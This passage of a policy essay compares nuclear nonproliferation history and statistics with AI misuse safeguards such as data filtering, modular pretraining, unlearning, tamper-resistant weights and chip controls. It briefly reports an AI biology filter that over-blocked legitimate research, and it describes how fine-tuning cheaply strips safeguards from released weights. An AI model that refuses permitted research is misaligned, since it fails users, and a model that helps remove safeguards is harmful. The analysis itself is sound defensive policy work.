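| Hosted access to a model with full safeguards, for a biological weapon | Get past the safeguards or the vetting, obtain materials and a laboratory, do the practical work, spread the agent | The model's owner, suppliers of biological materials, police and intelligence services |
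| A copy of the weights, for hacking | Obtain hardware, remove any trained refusals, find a way into a target | The target's defenders |
| A copy of the weights, for a biological weapon | Obtain hardware, remove any trained refusals, obtain materials and a laboratory, do the practical work, spread the agent | Suppliers of biological materials, police and intelligence services |
| An undisclosed weakness in cryptography | Develop a practical attack, find a system that still uses the weak method | Organisations that replace their cryptography in time |

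## Did peaceful nuclear programs spread the bomb?

Engineering mostly determines how much more work a country with a civilian nuclear program would need to do to build a weapon. Political scientists who have counted the cases disagree about whether governments went on to do that work, partly because "peaceful program" can mean a physics course, a research reactor, an enrichment plant or a power station running on imported fuel.

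Since 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to an electricity grid, 17 countries have sought nuclear weapons and seven have succeeded, by the count in political scientist Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Some of the 17 had a great deal of help with civilian nuclear technology, and others had almost none.

### India's research reactor

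In 1956 Canada agreed to build India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as foreign aid. The United States sold India the heavy water for it. Heavy water slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. India could make that fuel itself, and neither supplier could stop the reactor by withholding enriched uranium. India promised both countries that it would use what they supplied for peaceful purposes but did not have to let inspectors check.

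The CIRUS reactor started up in 1960. A few years later India opened a plant at Trombay, near Mumbai, that separated plutonium from the used fuel using a chemical process the United States had declassified. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with CIRUS plutonium. The government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its word, because the 1956 agreements did not expressly rule out a peaceful explosive. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main nuclear exporters began writing common rules for their sales.

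India is the clearest case of Atoms for Peace failing by its own standards. The suppliers gave India a good source of plutonium in exchange for a vague promise they could not check. The foreign reactor probably saved India years of work, though it might have built a bomb anyway, because it had capable physicists, its own uranium, and a strong motive after China's first nuclear test in 1964.

According to Miller, India also used its power program to justify the plants that made its weapons material. This did not fool Washington for long, because American intelligence agencies generally judged India's progress correctly or overestimated it. The United States imposed sanctions in the late 1970s but waived them when they interfered with its other aims in the region, and it did not stop India's weapons work.

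### A theft from a European fuel company

Pakistan's enrichment program also began with civilian technology, but nobody had offered it to Pakistan. In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch firm that did research for Urenco, a company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium for power stations. Khan went home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts, which Pakistan used to build an enrichment plant at Kahuta. No supplier had asked Pakistan for a promise about how it would use this technology, so it had made none.

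The stolen designs were only part of what Pakistan needed. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) describes how China deliberately helped Pakistan build a weapon, giving it highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design between 1981 and 1986. Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. Pakistan is thought to have assembled its first bomb in 1990, and it tested several in 1998. With Khan's help, it also passed sensitive technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002.

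Canada supplied Pakistan with a civilian power reactor, which began operating in Karachi in December 1972, eleven months after Pakistan's government launched its weapons program. The country's first bombs used enriched uranium that did not come from the reactor. The technology to enrich it leaked from a company laboratory in the Netherlands, whose owners had no intention of sharing anything with Pakistan. Tighter conditions on exports would not have prevented the leak, though better security at the laboratory might have.

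### Iran's reactor and its missing uranium

The United States supplied Iran with a small research reactor, which started up in Tehran in 1967. Iran then joined the NPT, promising not to seek weapons and accepting inspections. A West German company began building a power station at Bushehr in 1975, but the project stalled during the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. Miller dates the start of Iran's weapons program to that war, when no power reactor was running or under active construction.

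Iran's enrichment technology came from Pakistan, not from the American-supplied reactor in Tehran. But the reactor later gave Iran a reason to enrich further. In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent, far above the level a power station needs, and said it wanted the material as fuel for the reactor. The reactor did need fuel, but enriching to that level also takes most of the effort needed to reach weapons grade.

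American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its organised weapons work in 2003, and Iran denies that it ever had a weapons program. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent. Just before Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium at that level, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). With a little more enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's usual measure.

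Inspectors have not been able to account for this uranium since. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not said what happened to the uranium or let inspectors into the bombed sites. One day before the war, it had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA has not inspected that plant or verified its exact location, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026).

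A new war began on 28 February 2026, and air strikes again hit nuclear facilities. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes a draft that required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said soon after that inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). In October he was still asking for immediate access and reminding the UN Security Council that granting it was Iran's "legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

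By mid-November the IAEA was asking only for "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had just said that Iran would not send "a single atom" of its enriched material abroad. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Large-scale fighting had mostly stopped by then, but there was no settlement.

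In the three months before that meeting, inspectors visited only one Iranian site, the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Bushehr is the part of the program closest to what Atoms for Peace was supposed to produce. Russia eventually completed the plant, supplies its fuel and takes the used fuel back. The danger in Iran comes from the enrichment program, whose output Iran did not need because Russia supplied the fuel for its only large power station.

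At the start of December 2026, Iran had no known nuclear weapon, but it had nuclear latency, the weapon-building capacity that a state gains from a civilian nuclear program. Nobody outside Iran could say how much of that capacity had survived the bombing.

### Governments that depended on imported fuel

South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programs shortly before they began building power reactors in the 1970s. Their power programs gave Washington a way to put pressure on them, whereas the next steps towards a bomb should have become easier if civilian power helps a country build one.

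Taiwan imported more than 80 percent of its energy, most of it as oil, and planned to replace much of that oil with nuclear power from American fuel. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about their nuclear program, most said Taiwan had to accept because nuclear plants would soon provide half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

South Korea needed American equipment and fuel for its first nuclear plant, and the 1973 oil crisis had already hurt its economy. Canada also threatened to withhold power reactors unless South Korea gave up a planned reprocessing plant. South Korea and Taiwan both ended their weapons programs in the late 1970s. Taiwan later resumed some of the work, and the United States had to intervene again in 1988.

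Both countries faced other pressure besides the threat to their fuel supplies. They relied on the United States for their defence, and American threats to withdraw protection and foreign aid were very important. Miller admits that these are easy cases for his argument, since friends of the United States are more likely to give in to it. The cases show that dependence on fuel can add to other pressure, but it is much less clear that this dependence would have been enough by itself.

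Sweden is in some ways a better example, because its leaders planned from the start to use nuclear energy as a route to weapons. In the late 1940s they set up a program that would generate power and produce plutonium as a side effect. By the early 1960s the plan was in trouble, because the reactors used American heavy water, which Sweden had agreed to keep for peaceful purposes, and a reprocessing plant would not make economic sense until 1975 for such a small civilian program.

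Swedish officials then worked out that reactors using enriched uranium and ordinary water would be cheaper. These reactors would produce plutonium less suited to weapons, and their fuel would have to come from the United States, which would require inspections. Washington kept the price of enriched uranium low partly to encourage countries to choose such reactors. Sweden chose them. It had other reasons for giving up the bomb, but its engineers' efforts to build good power stations had made the weapons option steadily more expensive.

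Japan went much further with civilian technology. It built a large power industry from the 1960s and owns tonnes of separated plutonium, yet it has never had an active weapons program. American protection and strong public opposition to nuclear weapons are probably the main reasons. Miller argues that the industry is another reason, because a weapons program could deprive it of imported uranium and foreign customers. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, Japanese industry officials opposed even discussing a Japanese bomb, because this might endanger their reprocessing plans.

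West Germany also built many reactors and co-owned Urenco, but did not build a bomb. Miller lists Germany, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Iran among the countries that might have acquired nuclear weapons if American intelligence and pressure had not stopped them.

Critics of civilian programs can fairly reply that many of these countries still gained a latent capability to build weapons, even though they did not build any. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and that 15 of them had nuclear energy programs. He accepts that this outcome is imperfect, but notes that a country without a weapon cannot start a nuclear war. However, the capability can remain after the government that chose not to use it is gone.

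### What the statistics count

Individual cases can support almost any view of Atoms for Peace, so several political scientists have looked for a pattern across all countries. In a 2009 study, Fuhrmann found that civilian help raised the risk of proliferation. The study used more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, covering everything from training scientists to supplying power reactors. Fuhrmann also looked at India and Pakistan in more detail.

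Matthew Kroenig studied a much narrower category, which he calls sensitive assistance. It consists of enrichment and reprocessing technology, weapons material and bomb designs. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and three of them (Israel, China and Pakistan) had this help. Kroenig found that recipients were more likely to get the bomb, as were countries above a certain level of industrial development.

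His account of Israel makes the effect easy to believe. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, trained its scientists, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. In the same period, Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive nuclear help, but both refused, and Egypt never built a bomb.

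Kroenig's result is probably the least surprising of the group, because a country with a reprocessing plant and a bomb design is much closer to building a bomb. The result is also only partly about peaceful programs, since France and China knew they were helping to build weapons.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined help from the IAEA itself, whose job includes preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Miller's summary, they found that countries that received the agency's technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons.

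Miller asked whether nuclear power programs had the same effect. He counted a country as having a program if it had a power reactor operating or under construction. Twenty-eight countries had such a program at some point between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons. Several, such as Finland and Ukraine, had good reason to feel threatened.

Only five countries began seeking nuclear weapons after starting a nuclear energy program: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb. Iran's place on the list is also doubtful, because its energy program was dormant at the time.

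For the statistical test, Miller used data on each country for each year from 1954 to 2000 to check whether countries with reactors in one year were more likely to start a weapons program the next. The one-year gap reduces the risk of counting a reactor that a country built because it already wanted the bomb. He ran separate comparisons of how often weapons efforts succeeded, how well American intelligence agencies tracked them, and how often the United States imposed sanctions.

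| | With a nuclear energy program | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of starting a weapons program, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| The same, counting only reactors in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Countries seeking weapons since 1954 that acquired them | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons program | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
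| Years of weapons effort in which the country faced US sanctions, 1945–2000 | 29% | 8.9% |

In the first row, countries with energy programs were more than twice as likely as those without to start a weapons program in a given year. But the percentages represent only about four starts in 780 country-years with an energy program and about eleven in 5,418 without one. If energy programs made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

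Countries that can build power stations also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes weapons easier to build. After Miller adjusted for this, the odds of starting a weapons program were 40 percent higher in countries with energy programs, but the difference was far from statistically significant. In the same calculation, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. He ran nine versions of the test with different definitions and adjustments. None found a statistically significant effect, and in seven of them countries with energy programs had slightly lower odds of seeking the bomb.

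### Why the studies disagree

Fuhrmann and Miller can classify the same country in opposite ways. Miller lists more than twenty countries that signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which all sought nuclear weapons at some point and failed to get them. A study of agreements can count these five as recipients of civilian help that went on to seek the bomb, while a study of power reactors counts them as countries that sought the bomb without an energy program.

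Both approaches are valid, but Fuhrmann is more useful to a government deciding whether to train another country's physicists, and Miller to one deciding whether to sell a power station. Miller left out research reactors because many countries that own one, such as Norway, Ghana and Peru, never went on to generate nuclear power. He also thinks that testing whether nuclear knowledge in general is correlated with proliferation would be close to tautological, since building a bomb requires some nuclear knowledge.

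Another problem is that a government may ask for civilian help because it already wants a weapon. The agreements would then be a result of that ambition, and refusing to sign them might only have sent the government elsewhere. Suppliers' choices can also make the agreements look like a cause when they are not. In a separate study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers tend to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies. These countries often face serious threats, which are a common reason for wanting the bomb. Fuhrmann's finding that civilian help is most dangerous when a country faces a threat fits his explanation, but it would also fit if threats led to both the help and the pursuit of weapons.

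Miller's result has the same weakness in reverse. Countries that build power stations may be less interested in weapons, or more cautious about offending their neighbours, for reasons his data do not capture. He adjusts for rivalries, recent military disputes, nuclear-armed allies and openness to trade, but some doubt will remain because nobody can assign reactors to countries at random.

There are also so few cases that reclassifying North Korea changes one of the results in the table. Construction of a power reactor began there in 2002, under an agreement meant to freeze the country's weapons work, and stopped a year later. Miller counts North Korea as a country without an energy program. If he had counted it as having one, the success rate would have been 50 percent for countries with energy programs and under 30 percent for the rest. With another scholar's list of weapons programs, neither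 group has a clear advantage. The success rate is 50 percent with an energy program and 60 percent without one, or 55 and 50 percent if North Korea counts as having one. Miller acknowledges that rare events limit the power of his tests. His numbers are good evidence against a large effect of nuclear power on proliferation, but with so few cases, a modest effect could easily fail to show up.

The cases and the statistics support a narrower version of Weiss's charge that Atoms for Peace spread the bomb. Training, research reactors and, above all, enrichment and reprocessing helped some countries towards weapons. The early American program was generous with them, partly because commercial power was still years away. Power stations that ran on imported fuel mostly did not help countries towards weapons.

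### How a power program can hold a government back

Miller does not deny that reactors make a bomb technically easier. He argues that two political effects roughly cancel out this advantage.

Other countries are more likely to notice a weapons program in a country that also has nuclear power. Such a country buys equipment and material from foreign companies, which gives intelligence agencies many chances to collect information or recruit informants. Its reactors, laboratories and scientists are easy to find, and inspectors usually visit the main sites. A request for enrichment or reprocessing technology attracts even more attention when the country has too few reactors to justify the cost. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly blocked exports of these technologies to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or had stricter safeguards added.

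The intelligence figures in the table come from 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries. When a country also had a nuclear energy program, analysts underestimated its weapons program much less often but overestimated it much more often, and they were not significantly more accurate overall. A visible nuclear industry seems to have made analysts more suspicious without making them much better informed. Their suspicion still helps prevent surprises, but it can lead to pressure on a country that is further from a bomb than its accusers think. The sample may be skewed because the government chose which assessments to release.

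Iraq is the best example of what analysts can miss. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons program there, and thought that getting a bomb by the 1990s would depend heavily on a large reactor from abroad, preferably a power reactor. By then Iraq was secretly pursuing enrichment. It was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War exposed the program, and the discovery led to stronger inspection rules. Washington was also late to learn the full purpose of the plutonium reactors in North Korea and Israel, which both countries built without the cover of an energy program.

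The other effect is that sanctions do more damage to a country with a nuclear energy program. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working programs, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and a handful built nearly all the reactors for export. A country that depended on these suppliers and was caught seeking a weapon could lose its foreign aid, its reactor fuel, and the large share of its electricity that the fuel produced.

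Four countries acquired the bomb despite having energy programs, and in each case the threat of sanctions was weak or absent. France built reactors that made both electricity and weapons plutonium before the United States had a firm policy against proliferation. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whether or not they gave up the bomb. The United States waived its penalties on India and Pakistan. A supplier's leverage works only if the supplier is willing to use it, and suppliers often put other interests first.

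Whether peaceful nuclear programs spread the bomb also depends on who the suppliers are. In *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a shorter paper for policymakers, Miller (2017) worries mainly that American companies had lost much of the export market to Russia and others. The yearly data behind his main test end in 2000, when the United States had more to withhold. He says the old fear that nuclear power would spread weapons was perhaps a self-defeating prophecy, because governments that shared it worked hard to prevent this. If they stopped, his findings would no longer be a good guide.

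### Whether AI customers are easier to watch

Some of this applies to AI. A customer with hosted access sends every request to the model's owner, who can record it. No nuclear supplier could watch its customers so closely. False alarms may also be a problem with AI, as they were with nuclear power. American analysts tended to overestimate countries with visible nuclear industries, and Anthropic's biology filter blocked so much legitimate research that the company had to loosen it.

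But a country can avoid being watched by downloading a model and running it on its own computers. This resembles Iraq's secret program more than a power station, though it is much cheaper and breaks no rule. The governments with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do it, so a supplier's detailed records could mainly cover the customers that worry it least.

An AI supplier can cut off a hosted model almost at once, while a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it. But a customer can replace a model far more easily than a utility can replace its reactors or its source of fuel, especially if a free model is nearly as good. Withholding chips would take longer to affect the customer but would probably do more harm.

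Even a strong threat of this kind works only on customers with something to lose. Taiwan gave in because its government had to keep the economy supplied with electricity. A criminal group that loses an account can open another, or use a stolen or downloaded model. Miller's mechanisms are therefore more relevant to agreements between governments than to misuse by hackers or terrorists.

The nuclear record suggests that it is safer for governments to share services than capabilities. Selling another country the use of a model is more like supplying reactor fuel, while handing over weights or teaching engineers to train frontier models is more like the help that Fuhrmann and Kroenig found risky. O'Keefe's plan for sharing AI includes some of both. Theft is a risk with either approach. Khan stole centrifuge designs from a company that sold only fuel, and carrying off a copy of a model's weights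 would be easier than building a centrifuge plant.

The restraint that Miller describes also took time to develop. Taiwanese officials gave way when they expected nuclear power to provide half their electricity, not when they bought their first reactor. It isn't clear that any government yet depends on a foreign AI model to that degree.

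## Designing technology so that it is hard to misuse

A supplier that doubts its customers' promises can try to make its product harder to misuse. Nuclear specialists call the physical obstacles to misuse built-in barriers. These include the deadly radiation of used fuel and the low share of uranium-235 in fresh fuel. Institutional barriers are what people do to prevent misuse, such as inspecting plants, guarding material and refusing to sell it. Suppliers like built-in barriers because they keep working after an agreement breaks down or the inspectors leave, but a customer that has the product can try to get around them.

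### The hope of denaturing

The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed that an international authority run the dangerous plants and leave everyone else with material made safe by denaturing. Manufacturers denature industrial alcohol by adding something that makes it undrinkable. The authority would similarly mix uranium-235 or plutonium with other isotopes of the same element, which would spoil it for bombs but leave it useful as reactor fuel. Ordinary chemistry could not separate the isotopes again.

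The consultants thought that large power stations could run safely on denatured fuel with a little supervision. A country that seized the fuel from one station might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. By this estimate, countries and companies could generate about half of the world's atomic power, and the authority's own plants would generate the rest while making the fuel.

The report said that better bomb designs might one day make denatured material usable. Public discussion was less careful, and within two weeks General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called in a group of the project's leading scientists to correct it. Their statement, reprinted by an online archive as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, said that denaturing could not provide adequate safety by itself. Denaturing some materials would only make a bomb much weaker. Building plants to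 reverse the process would probably take one to three years, but a country that already had secret plants might reverse it in less than a year.

The idea has worked better for uranium than for plutonium. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) is in effect denatured, because removing the extra uranium-238 requires an enrichment plant. The unwanted isotopes in a power station's plutonium don't make it unusable for weapons. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) note in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* that such plutonium has already worked in a bomb.

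### Research reactors without weapons-grade fuel

Built-in barriers have had their clearest success in research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments and make medical isotopes. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States at first exported fuel for these reactors enriched up to 20 percent. It later exported fuel enriched to around 90 percent, because more enriched fuel gives a small reactor a more intense supply of neutrons. By the 1970s, universities and laboratories in many countries held uranium well suited to making weapons.

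In 1978 the Department of Energy began developing a replacement fuel enriched to just under 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that supplies a reactor's neutrons. The main difficulty was fitting nearly five times as much uranium into fuel plates of the same size, because a kilogram of this uranium contains about a fifth as much uranium-235 as a kilogram enriched to 93 percent. Engineers solved this with denser materials, including a compound of uranium and silicon that American regulators approved in 1988. Converted reactors usually lost a little performance but continued the same work.

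By the early 2020s, about 70 research reactors had switched from highly enriched uranium (HEU) to low-enriched uranium (LEU), and dozens of others had shut down. Several dozen still used HEU. Some of these are powerful reactors with cores so compact that no approved LEU fuel is dense enough for them. Most of the others could convert, because a research reactor needs a certain amount of uranium-235 but doesn't need it in weapons-grade form.

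### Giving up reprocessing

Reprocessing was harder to make safe, since its purpose is to separate plutonium. In October 1976, two years after India's nuclear test, President Gerald Ford said the United States would no longer regard reprocessing as a necessary and inevitable step in the nuclear fuel cycle. In April 1977, President Jimmy Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely and hoped that other countries would do the same.

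France and Britain continued, and Japan started its own plant that year. President Ronald Reagan lifted the American ban in 1981, but no company opened a commercial plant in the decades that followed, mainly because of cost. Planners had expected uranium to run short, which would have made recycled plutonium valuable, but as Kemp and his co-authors point out, uranium turned out to be more plentiful than predicted and much cheaper than plutonium as a fuel.

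Carter also proposed an international search for a safer fuel cycle, the steps from mining to waste storage. The search, called the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, ran from October 1977 to February 1980 and involved experts from more than 40 countries. They found no technical fix and concluded that technical measures could do a lot to prevent theft, but much less to stop a government that owned the plant and had decided to build a bomb.

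The 1946 *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* said that no atomic energy program could rule out making weapons material, whatever its operators intended. Later studies have generally agreed that no fuel cycle is proliferation-proof, though some are more resistant than others.

### Fuel just under 20 percent

Conversion to low-enriched uranium (LEU) relied on a limit of 20 percent uranium-235, and nuclear specialists now disagree about whether that limit is low enough. Many new reactor designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 10 and 20 percent. Most designers favour 19.75 percent, far above the level in today's power reactors.

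Kemp and colleagues traced the 20 percent enrichment limit back to Atoms for Peace. In 1954 the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos studied how usable uranium of different enrichments would be in a bomb, because the government was planning to export research reactors. The US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium enriched below 10 percent was unusable in any quantity, but that a country with enough uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent could use it in a bomb. The commission still allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20 percent, partly because reactors using less enriched fuel would cost more, but it limited the amounts. Later American security rules exempted any quantity below 20 percent. The reasons for the change remain classified.

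The exemption mattered little while only research reactors used such fuel, because each held too little for a weapon. Some of the new power reactors would hold several tonnes. Kemp and his co-authors, who include the weapons designer Richard Garwin, used unclassified data and a formula from the wartime bomb project to estimate the explosive yield. They found that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon. A bomb containing several hundred to 1,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent could match or exceed the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and 1,000 kilograms would form a ball 46 centimetres across. They want to limit power reactor fuel to 10 or 12 percent enrichment, or have operators guard larger amounts of HALEU as strictly as HEU.

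Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the argument unconvincing and said Kemp's group had almost ignored what a lower limit would cost nuclear technology. The group did mention the cost, but only briefly, saying many designs could go ahead with modest economic consequences. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, also objected in an open letter (2024).

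Other specialists argue that the form of the fuel matters as well as its enrichment. Some reactors would use pebbles containing tiny coated particles of uranium. *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels* calculates that a thief would have to take about 150,000 pebbles, roughly a two-year supply for one reactor, to get 1,000 kilograms of uranium. This is a strong reason not to worry about thieves, but it is less reassuring about a government that owns the reactor and can order two years' supply in the normal way.

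The yield estimate rests on public data, and Kemp and his co-authors called for the weapons laboratories to check it. In January 2025 Jill Hruby, who ran the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, said the agency was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). The physics is not yet settled, but the history already shows that the 20 percent line was partly a commercial compromise and was safe only when combined with a limit on quantity.

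### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering is the AI method most like denaturing. A language model gets most of its knowledge from training to predict huge amounts of text, so a developer can remove dangerous material from the text before training starts. The model then lacks that knowledge, so nobody can extract it.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch to test this. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, small compared with a frontier model, and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filter first flagged documents containing at least two keywords from a list for high-risk biology. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8 to 9 percent of all documents. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless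 ones back. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

The researchers tested the models with questions about biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. When the filtered models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. They did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

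The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. This is a large improvement, but the earlier safeguards were very weak. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that the computation needed to undo the filter would cost less than $100.

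O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computation is cheap, but expect the main obstacle to be getting the training material. The harmless dataset and test questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make. Someone collecting truly dangerous material would probably need help from an expert, who would need the model less. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the material being hard to find.

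For proteins, the material to leave out of the training data is easy to find. Maiwald's group, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied models that learn from protein sequences the way a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use these models to predict what a mutation will do, and developers usually publish the weights. The group trained versions with up to 3 billion weights on data that left out viral proteins. The largest filtered model was clearly worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins and about as good as before on other proteins, but most of the loss came from a single family of viruses.

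Further training on the missing sequences, which are mostly public, restored nearly all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took less than a day on one advanced chip and cost at most about $80. The scientists of 1946 expected reversing denaturing to take an industrial plant and at least a year. The cost of restoring a model rose with its size. If it kept rising in proportion to size, a model a hundred times larger would cost about $8,000 to restore, which would deter some amateurs but not governments.

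Filtering training data also becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

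The same experiment gives an idea of how much usefulness filtering removes. The models became useless for medicine, as intended, and slightly worse at the related subject of biology, but no worse at other sciences or the humanities. If a developer filtered out virology, the model would likewise be of little use to a vaccine laboratory.

Filtering therefore mainly protects released weights from people who lack the filtered-out material or the skill to train a model with it. It does not stop a user from supplying the material in a question. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered models did well on an "open-book" test that gave them a passage containing the answer. It also points out that a company hosting a filtered model could use this to give trusted customers a reference library that it withholds from everyone else.

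### One training run, several models

A company could serve both kinds of customer by training one model with virology and another without it, but training a frontier model twice is very expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found a cheaper way in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They added small modules to a model and arranged the training so that each module learned mainly from one kind of text, such as virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics. Switching a module off removed most of the model's knowledge of that subject and left the rest nearly intact. With four modules, one training run could replace five separate ones.

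On models with up to 5 billion weights, the method worked about as well as filtering. It would make a company's public and restricted products physically different, which Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are not. The company could publish the version without the modules or keep it on less secure servers, but a thief who copied the complete model would still get the modules.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

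Most developers would prefer to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a method called unlearning, because they could then correct mistakes without repeating the training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that unlearning can make models safer but also prevents some good uses of the same knowledge. Unlearning protects best against ordinary users who cannot alter the model.

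Unlearning has worked poorly against people who can alter the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that it tends to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Rathi and Radford found that a model trained on data they had filtered needed 13 times as much further training to regain the targeted knowledge as one treated with a leading unlearning method. The gap was wider for larger models. Unlearning probably falls short because a model's knowledge of a subject is spread through its weights and mixed with its other knowledge, so a small adjustment at the end of training only blocks the usual ways of reaching it.

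### Weights that resist alteration

Some researchers try to train a model's weights to resist later changes, so that restoring a dangerous ability would cost nearly as much as training a new model. This would protect a released model from tampering by people who download it, whom no company can monitor.

The results so far fall well short of that. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that the best such methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training. They can also make models less useful. O'Brien's group left out one well-known method partly because earlier tests had found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. The group found that another technique, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text, worked well alongside filtering. Unlike filtering alone, it stopped models from using dangerous information supplied in the question. But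 no combination withstood the hardest test the group devised.

Researchers have repeatedly shown that people can remove safeguards from models with released weights, but developers seldom report how well their own safeguards would resist removal. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one frontier release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining the model for harm before publishing it. OpenAI said the retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is useful evidence about one model, but it suggests that much of the model's safety came from its limited ability, so a more capable model would need a better safeguard.

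### Controls built into chips

Chips could carry barriers that software lacks, because a user can't copy or rewrite a chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reviews several proposals. A chip could produce a signed record of its work for outsiders to check, and could limit large jobs that lacked such a record. It could also confirm its location, which would help against smuggling. One network that American prosecutors broke up had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months.

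These controls target governments and companies that need thousands of chips to train a frontier model in secret or to run one on a large scale. They would not limit what a model can do for ordinary customers, but chip owners would give up some privacy and would depend on the makers of the controls. A government might not want its hospitals to rely on hardware that a foreign power could restrict.

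Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, hopes that such controls would let poorer countries keep using open models safely. But his own evidence shows that small versions of open models already run on ordinary computers, and that removing their safeguards takes very little computation. Older chips without the controls will also stay in use for years. Controls on chips could therefore help enforce limits on frontier training, but would do little about a model that is already public. Gomes accepts that no single layer is enough, and would add software safeguards, institutions and legal liability.

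### What a model can do without

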